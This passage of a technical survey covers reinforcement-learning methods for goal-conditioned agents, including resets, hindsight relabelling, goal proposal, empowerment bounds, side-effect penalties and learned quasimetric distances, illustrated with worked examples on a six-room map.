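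Wu and colleagues got much better results by resetting the scene whenever an object fell off the table or out of reach. In a version that also returned the arm to its usual pose between tasks, the resets raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14 to 64 per cent. But they probably weakened the robot's incentive to be careful, because knocking an object off the table meant starting the next task with a fresh scene.

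Wu and colleagues' most suggestive result compares training with a reset before every task to training with a reset every four tasks. They gave the trained robots four tasks in a row. Robots trained either way did about equally well on the first task. On the second, in sequences that had occurred in training, OpenVLA succeeded 40 per cent of the time when trained with resets every four tasks and 26 per cent when trained with resets before every task, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33 and 18 per cent of the time. By the fourth task, the less frequent resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's.

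This could mean that the robots had learned either to leave better scenes behind or to cope with bad ones. Another test by Wu and colleagues supports the second explanation. On single tasks in scenes with overlapping objects, SpatialVLA succeeded 64 per cent of the time after training with less frequent resets and 55 per cent after training with more frequent ones. Preparation can't explain that difference, because no robot had created those scenes. Letting each robot take over scenes that the other had left could help separate the two explanations.

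A return that stops at a boundary can also distort behaviour when the agent's own actions cause the boundary. In reset-free driving, for example, the car continues after a collision, but conventional training treats the collision as the end and drops all later reward. *ReBound* (2026) found that this amounts to a penalty for colliding that is absent from the reward function. In CRONOS, the instruction changes every 80 steps whatever the robot does, so this problem doesn't arise.

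### Follow-up instructions to a language model

A user may ask a language-model agent to fix a program and later ask it to add a feature to that program. Training gives the agent an incentive to make the first repair easy to build on if the score at the end covers both requests, but not if each is scored separately. In training on conversations between users and models, the reward for the outcome typically arrives when the conversation ends, according to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026).

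A reward based on the whole conversation may still not encourage a model to prepare for later goals. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards each reply according to its estimated effect on simulated later turns. This teaches the model to look ahead, but all the turns serve the same overall goal.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extend the return beyond a single attempt at a task. The agent gets up to three attempts, and the return for an action in attempt n is

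Gₙ = gₙ + Σ βᵐ⁻ⁿ gₘ, summed over later attempts m,

where gₙ is the return from that action to the end of attempt n, gₘ is the full return of a later attempt, and β is 0.6. An early attempt can therefore earn credit for information that helps a later one. Success rates rose by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may come from written reflections, which the agent also learned to produce between attempts. *MAGE* (2026) similarly splits the return into parts within and across episodes, but rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, every attempt restarts the same task from the same state, so the agent can prepare only by learning something.

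*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for saving functions that it reuses in a different task. The agent operates simulated apps by writing code, and it trains on two similar tasks in a row. The actions in each task get that task's own reward, which is 1 for success. If the agent solves both tasks and uses a function saved from the first to solve the second, the reward for the first task rises to 2. The second task also gets a bonus for the reuse.

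Wang and colleagues tested the agent on groups of three similar tasks. It completed all three in 60.7 per cent of the groups, compared with 55.4 per cent when it had trained with outcome rewards alone. Emptying its library of saved functions lowered the figure to 54.8 per cent and raised the number of steps per task from 12 to 16. The saved functions clearly helped, but these figures average three evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The bonus rewards using functions as well as writing them, and the designers chose in advance which form of preparation it would reward.

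None of these experiments isolates what an agent learns about preparation just from having its rewards summed over successive goals. One could test this by training the same agent twice on the same stream of tasks, cutting the return at each task boundary in one run and letting it continue in the other. A third agent would then start from the states that each run leaves behind. No such comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but the literature is large and fast-moving, so one may exist.

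## How goal proposals and hindsight relabelling widen coverage

In the cases so far, the designer fixes the goal prior before training. Many methods instead change the goals as the agent learns, either by proposing new ones or by attaching different goals to its past attempts. Both tend to widen state coverage, the range of states the agent visits during training. Wide coverage is different from keeping options open, though the two are easy to confuse.

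The reason to change the goals is visible in the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches:

I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S).

A proposer can raise H(G) by spreading the goals out. The policy lowers H(G | S) by reaching them, because an observer can then infer the goal from the state. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) points out that H(G) − H(G | S) equals H(S) − H(S | G). An agent that maximises this difference therefore has to visit many states and be able to choose which one it visits.

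Proposing a wider range of goals does not raise the mutual information until the agent learns to reach more of them. Suppose the agent on the six-room map has learned to reach only A and B, and each is the goal half the time. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If the proposer switches to six equally likely goals, and the agent enters A or B at random whenever it gets one of the other four, H(G) rises from 1 to 2.58 bits. But H(G | S) rises from 0 to 2.25 bits, so the mutual information falls to 0.33 bits. It rises to 2.58 bits only if the agent learns to reach all six rooms. Pong and colleagues note that a policy could ignore even diverse goals and stay in a single state, but their analysis assumes it does not.

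### Learning from a missed goal

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay (HER) in 2017 for tasks in which the agent is rewarded only at the goal. Suppose the goal is room E, and an untrained agent moves from S to L and then into B. HER makes use of this failure as follows:

1. The agent stores both moves together with the goal E. Neither move earned a reward.
2. It makes a copy of the attempt and replaces E with B, the room it did reach.
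3. It recalculates the rewards for the copy, where the move from L to B now counts as a success.
4. It trains on both versions. The copy teaches it how to get to B, although it was trying to get to E.

Hindsight relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one behaviour from data that another produced. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version, which makes several copies of each step and gives each copy a goal drawn at random from the states reached later in the same attempt.

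The goals the agent trains on therefore depend on which states it visits. An untrained agent that moves at random ends up in A or B half the time, although these rooms make up only a third of the original goals. If each attempt is stored once with its original goal and four times with the final room as the goal, A and B account for 47 per cent of the goals in training. As the agent gets better at reaching its original goals, the distribution of relabelled goals moves closer to the goal prior.

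HER cannot teach an agent about goals it never comes near. When Pitis and colleagues raised the height to which a simulated arm had to lift a box, the arm could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. If the arm never lifts the box, none of the relabelled copies of its experience have a goal in the air.

### When luck looks like skill

Each step is an unbiased sample of how the world responds, whatever goal the agent was pursuing, and Pitis and colleagues justify relabelling for this reason. But HER chooses the new goal based on what happened, so when outcomes are partly random, the relabelled copies for a given goal include the lucky successes and leave out the failures.

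Suppose the agent at L can pull a lever or take a chute. The lever leads to A half the time and to B otherwise. The chute leads to A 20 per cent of the time and to B otherwise. The agent has tried each 100 times with A as its goal. It has also taken the chute 900 times with B as its goal, because the chute leads there more often. Its memory holds each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the room the agent reached as the goal.

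| Action | Attempts with A as the original goal | Successes among them | Copies relabelled with A | Apparent success rate for A | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 100 | 50 | 50 | 67% | 50% |
| Chute | 100 | 20 | 200 | 73% | 20% |

An agent that trusted these figures would take the chute to reach A and fail four times out of five. The bias would disappear if the agent picked the new goals without looking at the outcome, because the copies would then include failures in the right proportion. The bias does not arise on the original map, where every move succeeds.

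The same bias can make an agent appear to have control that it lacks. If every attempt is relabelled with the room it ended in, the goal always matches the final state, so H(G | S) is zero. If the agent landed in one of the six rooms at random, the relabelled data would show 2.58 bits of mutual information even though its true empowerment would be zero. Measurements of an agent's control should therefore use the goals it was originally given.

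### Proposing rare goals

HER changes the goals of past attempts, but the agent still needs goals to pursue in new attempts. The designer may not know which states are possible, which makes it hard to draw goals uniformly from them. For a robot with a camera, almost all arrangements of pixels are meaningless, and only a tiny fraction show a scene the robot could bring about.

Skew-Fit gets round this by drawing goals from states the agent has already visited, with extra weight on the rare ones. If the agent visits state s with probability p(s), Skew-Fit multiplies its weight by p(s)ᵃ, where a lies between −1 and 0. The probability of choosing s as a goal is then proportional to

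p(s) · p(s)ᵃ = p(s)¹⁺ᵃ.

If the agent visits one state 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the goals keep that ratio with a = 0, split 75 to 25 with a = −0.5, and split evenly with a = −1. If the agent reaches every goal it gets and the process repeats with a = −0.5, the goals split 63 to 37 in the next round and 57 to 43 in the one after.

Setting a = −1 would equalise the goals in a single round only if the agent knew p(s) exactly. In practice, a neural network estimates p(s), and a small error in the estimate for a rare state can change that state's weight a lot. Values of a closer to 0 equalise the goals more slowly but are less sensitive to these errors.

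Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over the possible states under certain conditions. Every state must have some chance of being visited, which random actions can ensure if the agent can get from any state to any other. The states the agent reaches must also be at least as varied as its goals. A real robot trained with Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-designed reward. Skew-Fit proposed more images of an open door as goals than uniform sampling from past states did, so the robot practised opening the door more often.

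Pitis and colleagues went further in 2020 with MEGA, which proposes the rarest goals the agent has achieved. It draws 100 past states, discards those the agent now seems unlikely to reach, and picks the remaining state with the lowest estimated density. Once the agent gets there, it acts more randomly, which may carry it somewhere new. A variant called OMEGA gradually switches to the goals the designer wants as the agent's past states come to cover them.

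In a maze where a point must travel from one corner to the opposite corner, MEGA and OMEGA learned almost 100 times faster than the best earlier result. Standard HER failed. A version of Skew-Fit's more even sampling also failed, because most of its goals lay well inside the region the agent had already explored. These comparisons used three training runs per method.

Pitis and colleagues also distinguish the goals an agent pursues from the goals it is learning to reach, which matters for empowerment. In earlier methods, the agent pursued the same distribution of goals that it was trying to gain control over. With relabelling, an agent can pursue a goal just to collect data, then use that data to learn about other goals. A rare goal can therefore be worth pursuing even if nobody wants the agent to end up there.

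### Rare states can be dead ends

Coverage describes where an agent has been over many episodes, while keeping options open depends on what it can still reach from where it is now. For example, an agent that enters a different room in each of six episodes covers all the rooms but ends every episode with no options left. If it waited at S in all six episodes instead, it would keep every option open but cover only S.

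On the six-room map, a proposer that favours rare states leads the agent away from empowerment. Suppose the agent has visited each room equally often in 600 episodes, and any state can be a goal.

| State | Visits in 600 episodes | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| S | 600 | 2.58 bits |
| R | 400 | 2 bits |
| L | 200 | 1 bit |
| Each final room | 100 | 0 bits |

The agent has to pass through R to reach any of the four rooms behind it, so it has always visited R at least as often as any of those rooms. The proposer therefore sends it into a final room, where its empowerment is zero. This is harmless on the map because the agent is reset to S for the next episode. Without resets, the agent could not explore any further after following the first proposal.

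Pitis and colleagues saw something similar when a simulated arm had to stack two blocks on a table with no raised edge. MEGA's performance began to decline after about 5 million steps because the agent had started pursuing goals off the table. Such goals were rare because they were hard to achieve, and a block that has fallen off the table can no longer be stacked. OMEGA remained stable because it eventually concentrated on the designer's goals. Pitis and colleagues warn that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may start setting unsafe ones.

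Whether pursuing rare states increases an agent's options or leads it to dead ends depends on the layout of the world. In the grid with the key, an untrained agent rarely holds the key, so a proposer that favours rare states would set getting the key as a goal, which would let the agent reach more of the grid.

### Learning how large the goal set should be

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) proposes a method that comes closer to the definition of empowerment because it learns the distribution of goals together with the policy. Its objective, Goal-Conditioned Empowerment, is a lower bound on the mutual information from a starting state s₀:

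H(Z | s₀) + E[ log q(Z | s₀, Sₙ) ],

where Z is the goal, Sₙ is the state after n actions, and q is the fixed Gaussian that Choi and colleagues used for goal-conditioned training. The goals are spread evenly over a box, and a second policy chooses the box's position and size for each starting state. A larger box raises the entropy term, but goals that the agent can't reach lower the other term.

Choosing the box is a maximum-entropy bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice and receives a reward that includes a bonus for the entropy of the goals. Training alternates between practising goals in and near the current box and adjusting the box to fit what the agent can now reach.

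Suppose an agent on a line can get up to 10 units from its start in either direction, and stops at that limit if its goal is farther away. Let the box extend w units each way, and let the Gaussian have a spread of 1. The entropy is ln(2w). For w above 10, the unreachable goals lower the total by (w − 10)³/(6w) on average. The total is greatest when w ≈ 11.4, which puts the edge of the box just beyond the agent's limit.

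A single policy is bad at learning to reach distant goals, so the method stacks several policies. Each policy above the lowest chooses a goal for the one below it, from the box of goals that the lower policy has learned to reach. If each level can take up to 10 actions, two levels cover up to 100 basic steps and three cover up to 1,000.

In an open field, a four-level agent controlling the simulated Ant learned to pursue goals across 800 by 800 units. The longest journeys took more than 13 minutes. In published results, DIAYN covered 4 by 4 units, and DADS, another skill-learning method, covered part of a 30 by 30 area. These figures come from different experiments, but DIAYN and DADS also failed in the paper's direct tests on two smaller tasks.

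The agent's goals were only positions of its body, and a box of positions works well in an open field. The method would struggle in a maze, because the box stops growing when the states next to it are unreachable. The method also needs a model of how the world responds to actions.

Goal-Conditioned Empowerment maximises over the distribution of goals, as the definition of empowerment requires, though only over box-shaped distributions. But the starting state s₀ is still given, so the objective doesn't reward the agent for moving to a place where the box would be larger. A higher-level policy may well prefer such places, because it can choose more distant subgoals from there, but only if those subgoals help it reach its own goal.

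### Rewarding an unpredictable future

HER, Skew-Fit, MEGA and Goal-Conditioned Empowerment all predate 2025 and belong to the history of the field. A more recent method comes closer to rewarding open options, without proposing any goals. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward the agent for states and actions from which its future is hard to predict. If the learned model is perfect, the average reward for taking action a in state s is

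−D( p(s₊ | s, a) ‖ p(s₊) ),

where s₊ is a future state, p(s₊) is the distribution of future states over all the agent's past experience, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reward is highest when the action reveals little about where the agent will be later.

If we count only the final rooms as future states, and the agent has visited all six equally often, the reward is −0.58 bits for moving to R, −1.58 bits for moving to L, and −2.58 bits for entering a final room. Empowerment gives the same order, whereas DIAYN's reward was higher at L than at R.

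The agreement depends on the agent controlling what happens next. If R were a trapdoor that dropped the agent at random into one of the four rooms behind it, moving there would still earn −0.58 bits, more than moving to L, but the agent would have no control at R and 1 bit of control at L. Averaged over states and actions, the divergence in the formula is the mutual information between what the agent does and where it ends up. The reward is the negative of that divergence, so it isn't an empowerment reward.

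Mohamed and colleagues found that a screen showing random noise did not distract their agent. Noise that changes at every step doesn't help the model match futures to actions, so the model learns to ignore it. The trapdoor is different because its result is permanent.

Mohamed and colleagues compare their method with ETD, which rewards the agent for getting far from the states it has already visited in the episode. They describe ETD as looking backward and their own method as looking forward, to states from which more futures are possible. The two methods covered about the same amount of a maze with a simulated Ant. ETD did better when a robot arm had to move a cube between bins. The forward-looking method did much better in the survival game Crafter, and Mohamed and colleagues speculate that this is because it looks forward.

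The agent also unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than three earlier exploration methods. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated humanoid learned to escape by jumping over the wall, a behaviour that none of the other methods produced. These results show that the reward produces wide exploration, but not whether the agent prefers states it can control to states where the outcome depends on chance.

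### Exploring with a single goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent can explore widely with only one goal. They had the agent pursue the same difficult goal in every episode, such as getting a block into the correct bin, and gave it no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

The agent used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a model to recognise which future states follow from which states and actions. On three robot-arm tasks and one maze, it first reached the goal after an average of about 3,000 to 16,000 attempts, depending on the task. A random policy never succeeded in 400,000 attempts at the maze or 600,000 at each of the arm tasks. Before its first success with the arm, the agent learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up.

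Liu and colleagues also trained the same algorithm on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. The agent trained only on the single hard goal succeeded considerably more often on all four tasks. Wide exploration therefore doesn't require a wide goal prior.

The agent collected all its data while pursuing one goal, but it updated its policy on many goals, drawn from the states it had visited. When Liu and colleagues updated the policy on the single goal alone, performance fell. The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, because one goal was enough only for collecting data.

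A follow-up explains how one goal can lead to so much exploration. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, show that the agent in effect maximises an implicit reward,

ψ(s)·ψ(g),

where ψ is the learned representation of a state. The reward measures how similar a state looks to the goal. At the start of training the model has learned nothing, so nearly every state looks like the goal. As the agent explores, the model learns to tell the visited states apart, and the features they share with the goal don't help with that. Visited states therefore lose their similarity to the goal, and the agent moves on to places that still look promising. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent keeps to that route.

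Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this exploration in small problems without a neural network, so it doesn't depend on one. Their proof assumes that learning about other states leaves the representation of the goal unchanged, which they consider realistic when those states are far from the goal. That may be why an impossible goal works less well. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze a goal it couldn't reach, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left many states unexplored.

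Later work suggests that long tasks also need intermediate goals. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or a curriculum of goals. Their method, C-Slerp, uses contrastive representations to compute waypoints between the current state and the goal, with more waypoints for harder problems. Performance was substantially worse when the number of waypoints was fixed. Agents trained with two strong exploration methods that reward novelty never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

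These waypoints are also goal proposals, but C-Slerp chooses them because they lie on the way to a goal, whether or not they are rare. This kind of exploration need not make the agent prefer open options. An agent on the six-room map whose only goal was room F might search every room before finding F. After that it would always go through R to F, even if F were the only room behind R.

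## Control over states and control over what the goals mention

Goal proposal and relabelling change how often each goal comes up in training, but what the goals specify also matters. So far, each goal has been a full state. In practice, a designer usually specifies only a few features, such as a ball's final position, and leaves the robot's position open. The goal map f picks these features out of the full state s, so the agent reaches goal g when f(s) = g.

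An agent can't have more control over these features than it has over the full state. Anyone who knows S can work out f(S), so the information that S carries about the code Z splits into two parts:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; f(S)) + I(Z; S | f(S)).

The last term is what the rest of the state reveals about Z to someone who already knows f(S). It is never negative, so I(Z; f(S)) can't exceed I(Z; S). Putting f(S₊) in place of S₊ in the definition of potential empowerment gives goal-relative empowerment,

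E_f(s) = max I(Z; f(S₊) | S₀ = s), over all sets of skills,

which is at most E_pot(s).

Training on such goals rewards the agent for controlling the features in f and whatever it needs to change them. In the grid with the key, for example, the agent learns to fetch the key so that it can reach goals behind the lock, even if the key is not part of any goal. The robot in AntSoccer walked to the ball for a similar reason. If an object is neither part of a goal nor useful for reaching one, the agent gets no reward for learning to control it.

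### Three goals on the six-room map

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the agent at S learns which it is just after its first move. It can reach two of the goals from L but only one from R, so it succeeds two-thirds of the time if it enters L and one-third if it enters R. It should always enter L, although R has twice the full-state empowerment.

Goal-relative empowerment is equal at L and R, which matches neither ranking. The goal map has four values here: A, B, C and "none of the goals". From L the agent can reach A or B. From R it can reach C, or it can enter D, E or F, which all map to "none of the goals". Each branch therefore offers two distinguishable outcomes, or 1 bit.

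The bit at R measures real control, because the agent can decide whether to end up in C. But half of that control is the ability to miss every goal, which never helps the agent succeed. Adding D as a fourth equally likely goal makes the success rates equal but the bits unequal.

| Measure | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Full-state empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Goal-relative empowerment, goals A, B and C | 1 bit | 1 bit |
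| Success, goals A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Goal-relative empowerment, goals A, B, C and D | 1 bit | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Success, goals A, B, C and D | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent can still prefer L when D, E and F have some value. If A, B and C are equally likely goals, R becomes the better choice only when D, E and F together make up more than a quarter of the goals.

### When more bits guarantee more reward

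Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, under one kind of prior, more information does guarantee more reward. Their agent has already learned a set of skills from state s. Someone then draws a reward function r at random, and the agent uses the skill with the highest expected reward. Its adapted reward is the average result,

W(s) = E[ max E[ r(S₊) ] ],

where the maximum is over skills and the outer average is over reward functions. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In the simplest version, the variance equals the number of states. This prior is isotropic, meaning that it favours no state or combination of states. The theorem is

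W(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8 and the information in nats.

In other words, the adapted reward is at least about a third of the number of bits.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that larger differences between the skills' occupancy measures guarantee a larger adapted reward. The best skill earns at least as much as any particular skill, and at least as much as the average over all skills. Both of these have an expected reward of zero over the random draw of r, so choosing the better of the two earns, on average, half the average gap between them. The second step shows that skills can't carry much information unless their occupancy measures differ substantially.

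If we count only the final rooms on the six-room map, the adapted reward is 1.38 at L, 2.52 at R and 3.10 at S. These values are well above the minimums the theorem guarantees, which are 0.34, 0.69 and 0.89. All three measures rank the states in the same order.

### Fewer bits, better prospects

A guaranteed minimum for each state doesn't ensure that the state with more bits is the better one. Ji and colleagues show this by comparing two examples. In the first, the agent has two skills, and each always reaches its own room. In the second, it has three skills, and each reaches its own room with probability 23/30 and each of the other two rooms with probability 7/60.

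| Measure | Two reliable skills | Three less reliable skills |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Adapted reward, variance equal to the number of rooms | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Adapted reward, variance of 1 in both | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Success if all five rooms are equally likely goals | 40% | 46% |

The second row follows their scaling, which gives the three-room example more variable rewards. When the variance is the same in both examples, the reliable skills come out slightly ahead, but a small change restores the counterexample. If the three skills work 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lead to either of the other two rooms with equal probability, they have 0.66 bits and an adapted reward of 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the reliable skills.

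The last row applies to an agent that learns its goal only after choosing between the two starting states. The three less reliable skills give it a better chance of success even without the repair. Compared with three perfectly reliable skills, they provide 64 per cent fewer bits of empowerment but only 23 per cent fewer successes. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore give up some success for reliability.

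### Many bits in a small space

The guarantee also does not hold in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. Suppose a robot has 1,024 skills, and each one moves its hand to a different point within a centimetre of the same spot. With γ = 0.9, the skills carry 9 bits of information about the future state. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.018. More points in the same space would add bits without raising this limit, and with a continuum of points the empowerment is unbounded.

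The isotropic prior gives every state an independent reward, so two neighbouring points can have very different values, but a reward based on distance to a goal changes smoothly from point to point. If a robot's goals are positions around a room and its penalty is the distance to the goal, it gains almost nothing by choosing among 1,024 points a millimetre apart. The choice would matter more if each goal required the robot to reach an exact point.

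Uneven priors cause a different failure. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, or the reverse, while C, D, E and F are always worth 0. An agent that is at L when it learns the reward can always get 1, while an agent at R always gets 0, despite having 2 bits of empowerment.

In the general version of the theorem, Ji and colleagues multiply the guaranteed minimum by the square root of the smallest variance that the prior gives to any combination of state rewards, relative to the isotropic prior. If some combination never varies, the guaranteed minimum is zero. They construct worlds where the number of bits is arbitrarily large but the benefit of adapting is zero, even with the total reward variance held fixed.

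The three-goal prior is uneven in this sense because D, E and F never carry a reward, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The relevant question for an agent trained on goals is whether it can control the things that vary across its goals.

### Empowering someone else

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, had already proved a bound of this kind for a robot that helps a human. Their robot tries to increase the human's effective empowerment without working out what she wants. Let E be the discounted sum, over time, of the information that each of her actions carries about a future state. If V is the average value that she achieves across possible reward functions, the bound is

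√E ≤ (β/e) · V.

Here e is about 2.718. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), a model known as Boltzmann rationality, where β measures how strongly she favours better actions. The guaranteed value grows with the square root of E, so E has to quadruple for the guarantee to double.

The proof requires a discount factor close to 1, so that the future state usually lies far ahead. It also assumes that the human can eventually reach every state, and uses this to argue that her long-run location depends on her policy and not on her current state. A single action then carries information about the distant future only by revealing which reward function she is pursuing. It can reveal much about her reward function only if she strongly prefers some actions to others, and under Boltzmann rationality this requires the actions to differ in value. The argument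 doesn't work on the six-room map, because the first move permanently rules out some of the rooms.

The bound also assumes a uniform prior over reward functions. Myers and colleagues note that other priors require a correction term that favours the states more likely to be rewarded. With goals A, B and C, this term would have to correct for empowerment also counting D, E and F. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) make the same uniform-prior assumption in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, where they propose empowerment as a proxy for the general capability of language-model agents.

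Maximising the human's empowerment did help in simulation. In three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a model that imitates human players, in place of a real person. The pair scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 when the assistant acted at random. Since cooking requires moving ingredients and dishes, helping the simulated player control these objects probably also helped with the task.

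Myers and colleagues also describe a case where increasing people's empowerment would be the wrong way to help them. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having a child. Pursuing a goal can use up options that a person is glad to give up.

### One feature at a time

A designer who states goals in a few features also has to consider what happens to the rest of the state. Goal-conditioned training gives the agent no reason to preserve features outside f unless it needs them. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, deal with this by assigning each skill a target variable and penalising changes to the others. The state comes as a list of variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up a hammer. The skill's reward is

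(discovery reward for the target variable) − (penalty for changes to other variables).

The first term applies an existing method, such as VIC or DIAYN, to the target variable alone. The second compares the states at the start and end of the skill. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a skill's side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between these two states. Because position is also a variable, the agent learned to collect an object and then return to its starting position.

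An earlier method, DUSDi, instead minimises the mutual information between a skill's code and the variables the skill isn't meant to control. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this doesn't penalise side effects that every skill shares. If a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee whichever skill it uses, the state of the cup doesn't depend on the skill, so the penalty is zero.

They compared the methods in three grid worlds, with 16 skills in each. In the first, which had four rooms containing four tools, the agent carried out skills one after another, and they plotted the share of states it could reach against the number of skills in the chain. Focusing the skills raised the area under this curve from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC and from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN. DUSDi did about as well, because it also learned separate skills for picking up each tool.

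The other two worlds tested side effects. In ForageWorld, the agent had to collect resources without walking over delicate plants. In MudWorld, it had to go through mud to get treasure while leaving fewer than five muddy cells. To simulate a badly specified goal, Colaço Carr and colleagues trained agents on rewards that left out the plants and the muddy cells. Over 50 training runs per method, only the agents with focused skills did well at the true task in both worlds. The others earned the reward they had trained on but did worse at the true task as a result.

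This success came from the penalty. When Colaço Carr and colleagues set it to zero in MudWorld, the agents with focused skills could not complete the task, even when they trained on the true reward. Specifying which feature to control was therefore not enough to protect the others. The method also depends on the designer listing the right variables, because the penalty can't protect a plant that isn't included in the state.

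A penalty on side effects can also discourage an agent from gaining control. In the grid with the key, an agent using a skill that targets position would incur a penalty for ending with the key, even though the key lets it reach more positions. In this case, preserving the state of the world conflicts with preserving the agent's options.

### Features that follow from control

Instead of asking a designer for the features, one can let the agent learn which features matter for control. Bastankhah and colleagues analyse this approach in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*. They divide the state into three parts:

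- controllable features, which the agent's actions affect;
- features that the agent can't affect but that influence what its actions do;
- features that the agent can't affect and that make no difference to its control.

For a sailing boat, these might be its position, the wind and the colour of the clouds. The boat needs to respond to the wind, but it can't reach any new distribution over positions by responding to the clouds. Observing the clouds also gives no information about which skill the boat is following. Bastankhah and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores the third part of the state. They also assume that training selects the simplest policies and representations, because other optimal sets may respond to that part.

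They tested the result by adding random noise to observations from a simulated maze and the Ant, and to images of a kitchen. Without any explicit pressure towards simplicity, METRA learned representations that varied at least about 1,000 times as much with the real state as with the noise. Agents that later trained for a task on these representations did much better than agents trained on the raw, noisy observations. In Choi and colleagues' windy point mass, learning the spread of q similarly reduced the weight of a dimension that the agent could barely control.

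However, empowerment may not retain every useful feature. The discriminator has to represent both the starting state and the future state. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the first representation captures what the agent can do from the starting state, while the second captures how the agent could have reached the future state. They recommend using the second for goals, because it treats two states as the same goal if the same policies reach them. But it would also treat the open and locked doors in their earlier example as the same goal, even though they give the agent different amounts of control.

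In some worlds, even both representations together lose some feature that matters for control. Bastankhah and colleagues can rule this out if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and, for any two of its states, some starting point leads to both in the same fixed number of steps. The learned representation of future states then distinguishes all the states in that part.

On the six-room map, the agent can reach any final room from S in two steps, so a representation based on maximal control distinguishes all six. A goal map for A, B and C merges D, E and F into one outcome. Training on a fixed goal map therefore preserves only the distinctions that matter for its goals, whereas empowerment also preserves others that might matter for a later task.

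### How broad a goal prior is

The number of goals is a poor measure of how broadly an agent has to control its world. Suppose one robot must move a ball to any of 1,024 cells on a floor, and another must set ten independent on/off switches to any of their 1,024 combinations. With a uniform prior over goals, the goal has 10 bits of entropy in both cases, so perfect success requires 10 bits of mutual information between the goal and the outcome. But the first robot has to control only the position of one ball, while the second has to control ten switches.

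Dividing the floor into a million cells would double the first robot's 10 bits to about 20. The robot would have to place the ball more precisely, but training would still not reward it for controlling anything unrelated to the ball. If it learned its goal late, it could best prepare by getting into a good position to move the ball. It would have no reason to keep a door open unless the ball, or the robot on its way to the ball, might need to go through.

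A goal that mentions only one feature can require control over many others. If a robot has to move a ball that is behind a locked door, and its battery is low, it may have to find a key and a charger first. To judge how broad a goal prior is, we have to look at both which features the goals mention and what the agent must control to change them. An agent may learn less about controlling its surroundings from a thousand goals for a ball on an empty floor than from a single goal for a ball behind a locked door.

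## Learned distances as maps of what is reachable

A robot may be only a metre from a ball but need many steps to reach it because it has to fetch a key first. A goal-conditioned objective based on straight-line distance includes only that metre. Several methods instead learn how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal, so the learned distance includes the detour for the key.

A distance of this kind can differ by direction, because some moves can't be undone. On the six-room map, R is one step from S, but S is infinitely far from R. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. It is never negative, it is zero from any state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality,

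d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

The best route from s to g can't be longer than a route through any third state w, because the route through w is one of the possible routes. An ordinary distance must also be the same in both directions.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the lowest cost of getting from one state to another is a quasimetric in any world, and that every quasimetric is the lowest cost in some world. This holds only for optimal behaviour, since the costs under an agent's present policy may break the triangle inequality. A quasimetric therefore describes what an agent could do, as potential empowerment does.

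### Ranking states by distance

Suppose an agent needs d steps to reach its goal and then stays there. It spends a discounted share γᵈ of its time at the goal. The average over the goal prior is

K(s) = Σ p(g) γ^d(s, g), summed over goals g.

With γ = 0.9 and six equally likely rooms, K is 0.81 at S, because every room is two steps away. At R, four rooms are one step away and the other two are unreachable, so K is 0.60. At L, only two rooms are reachable, so K is 0.30. In a final room, K is 0.17.

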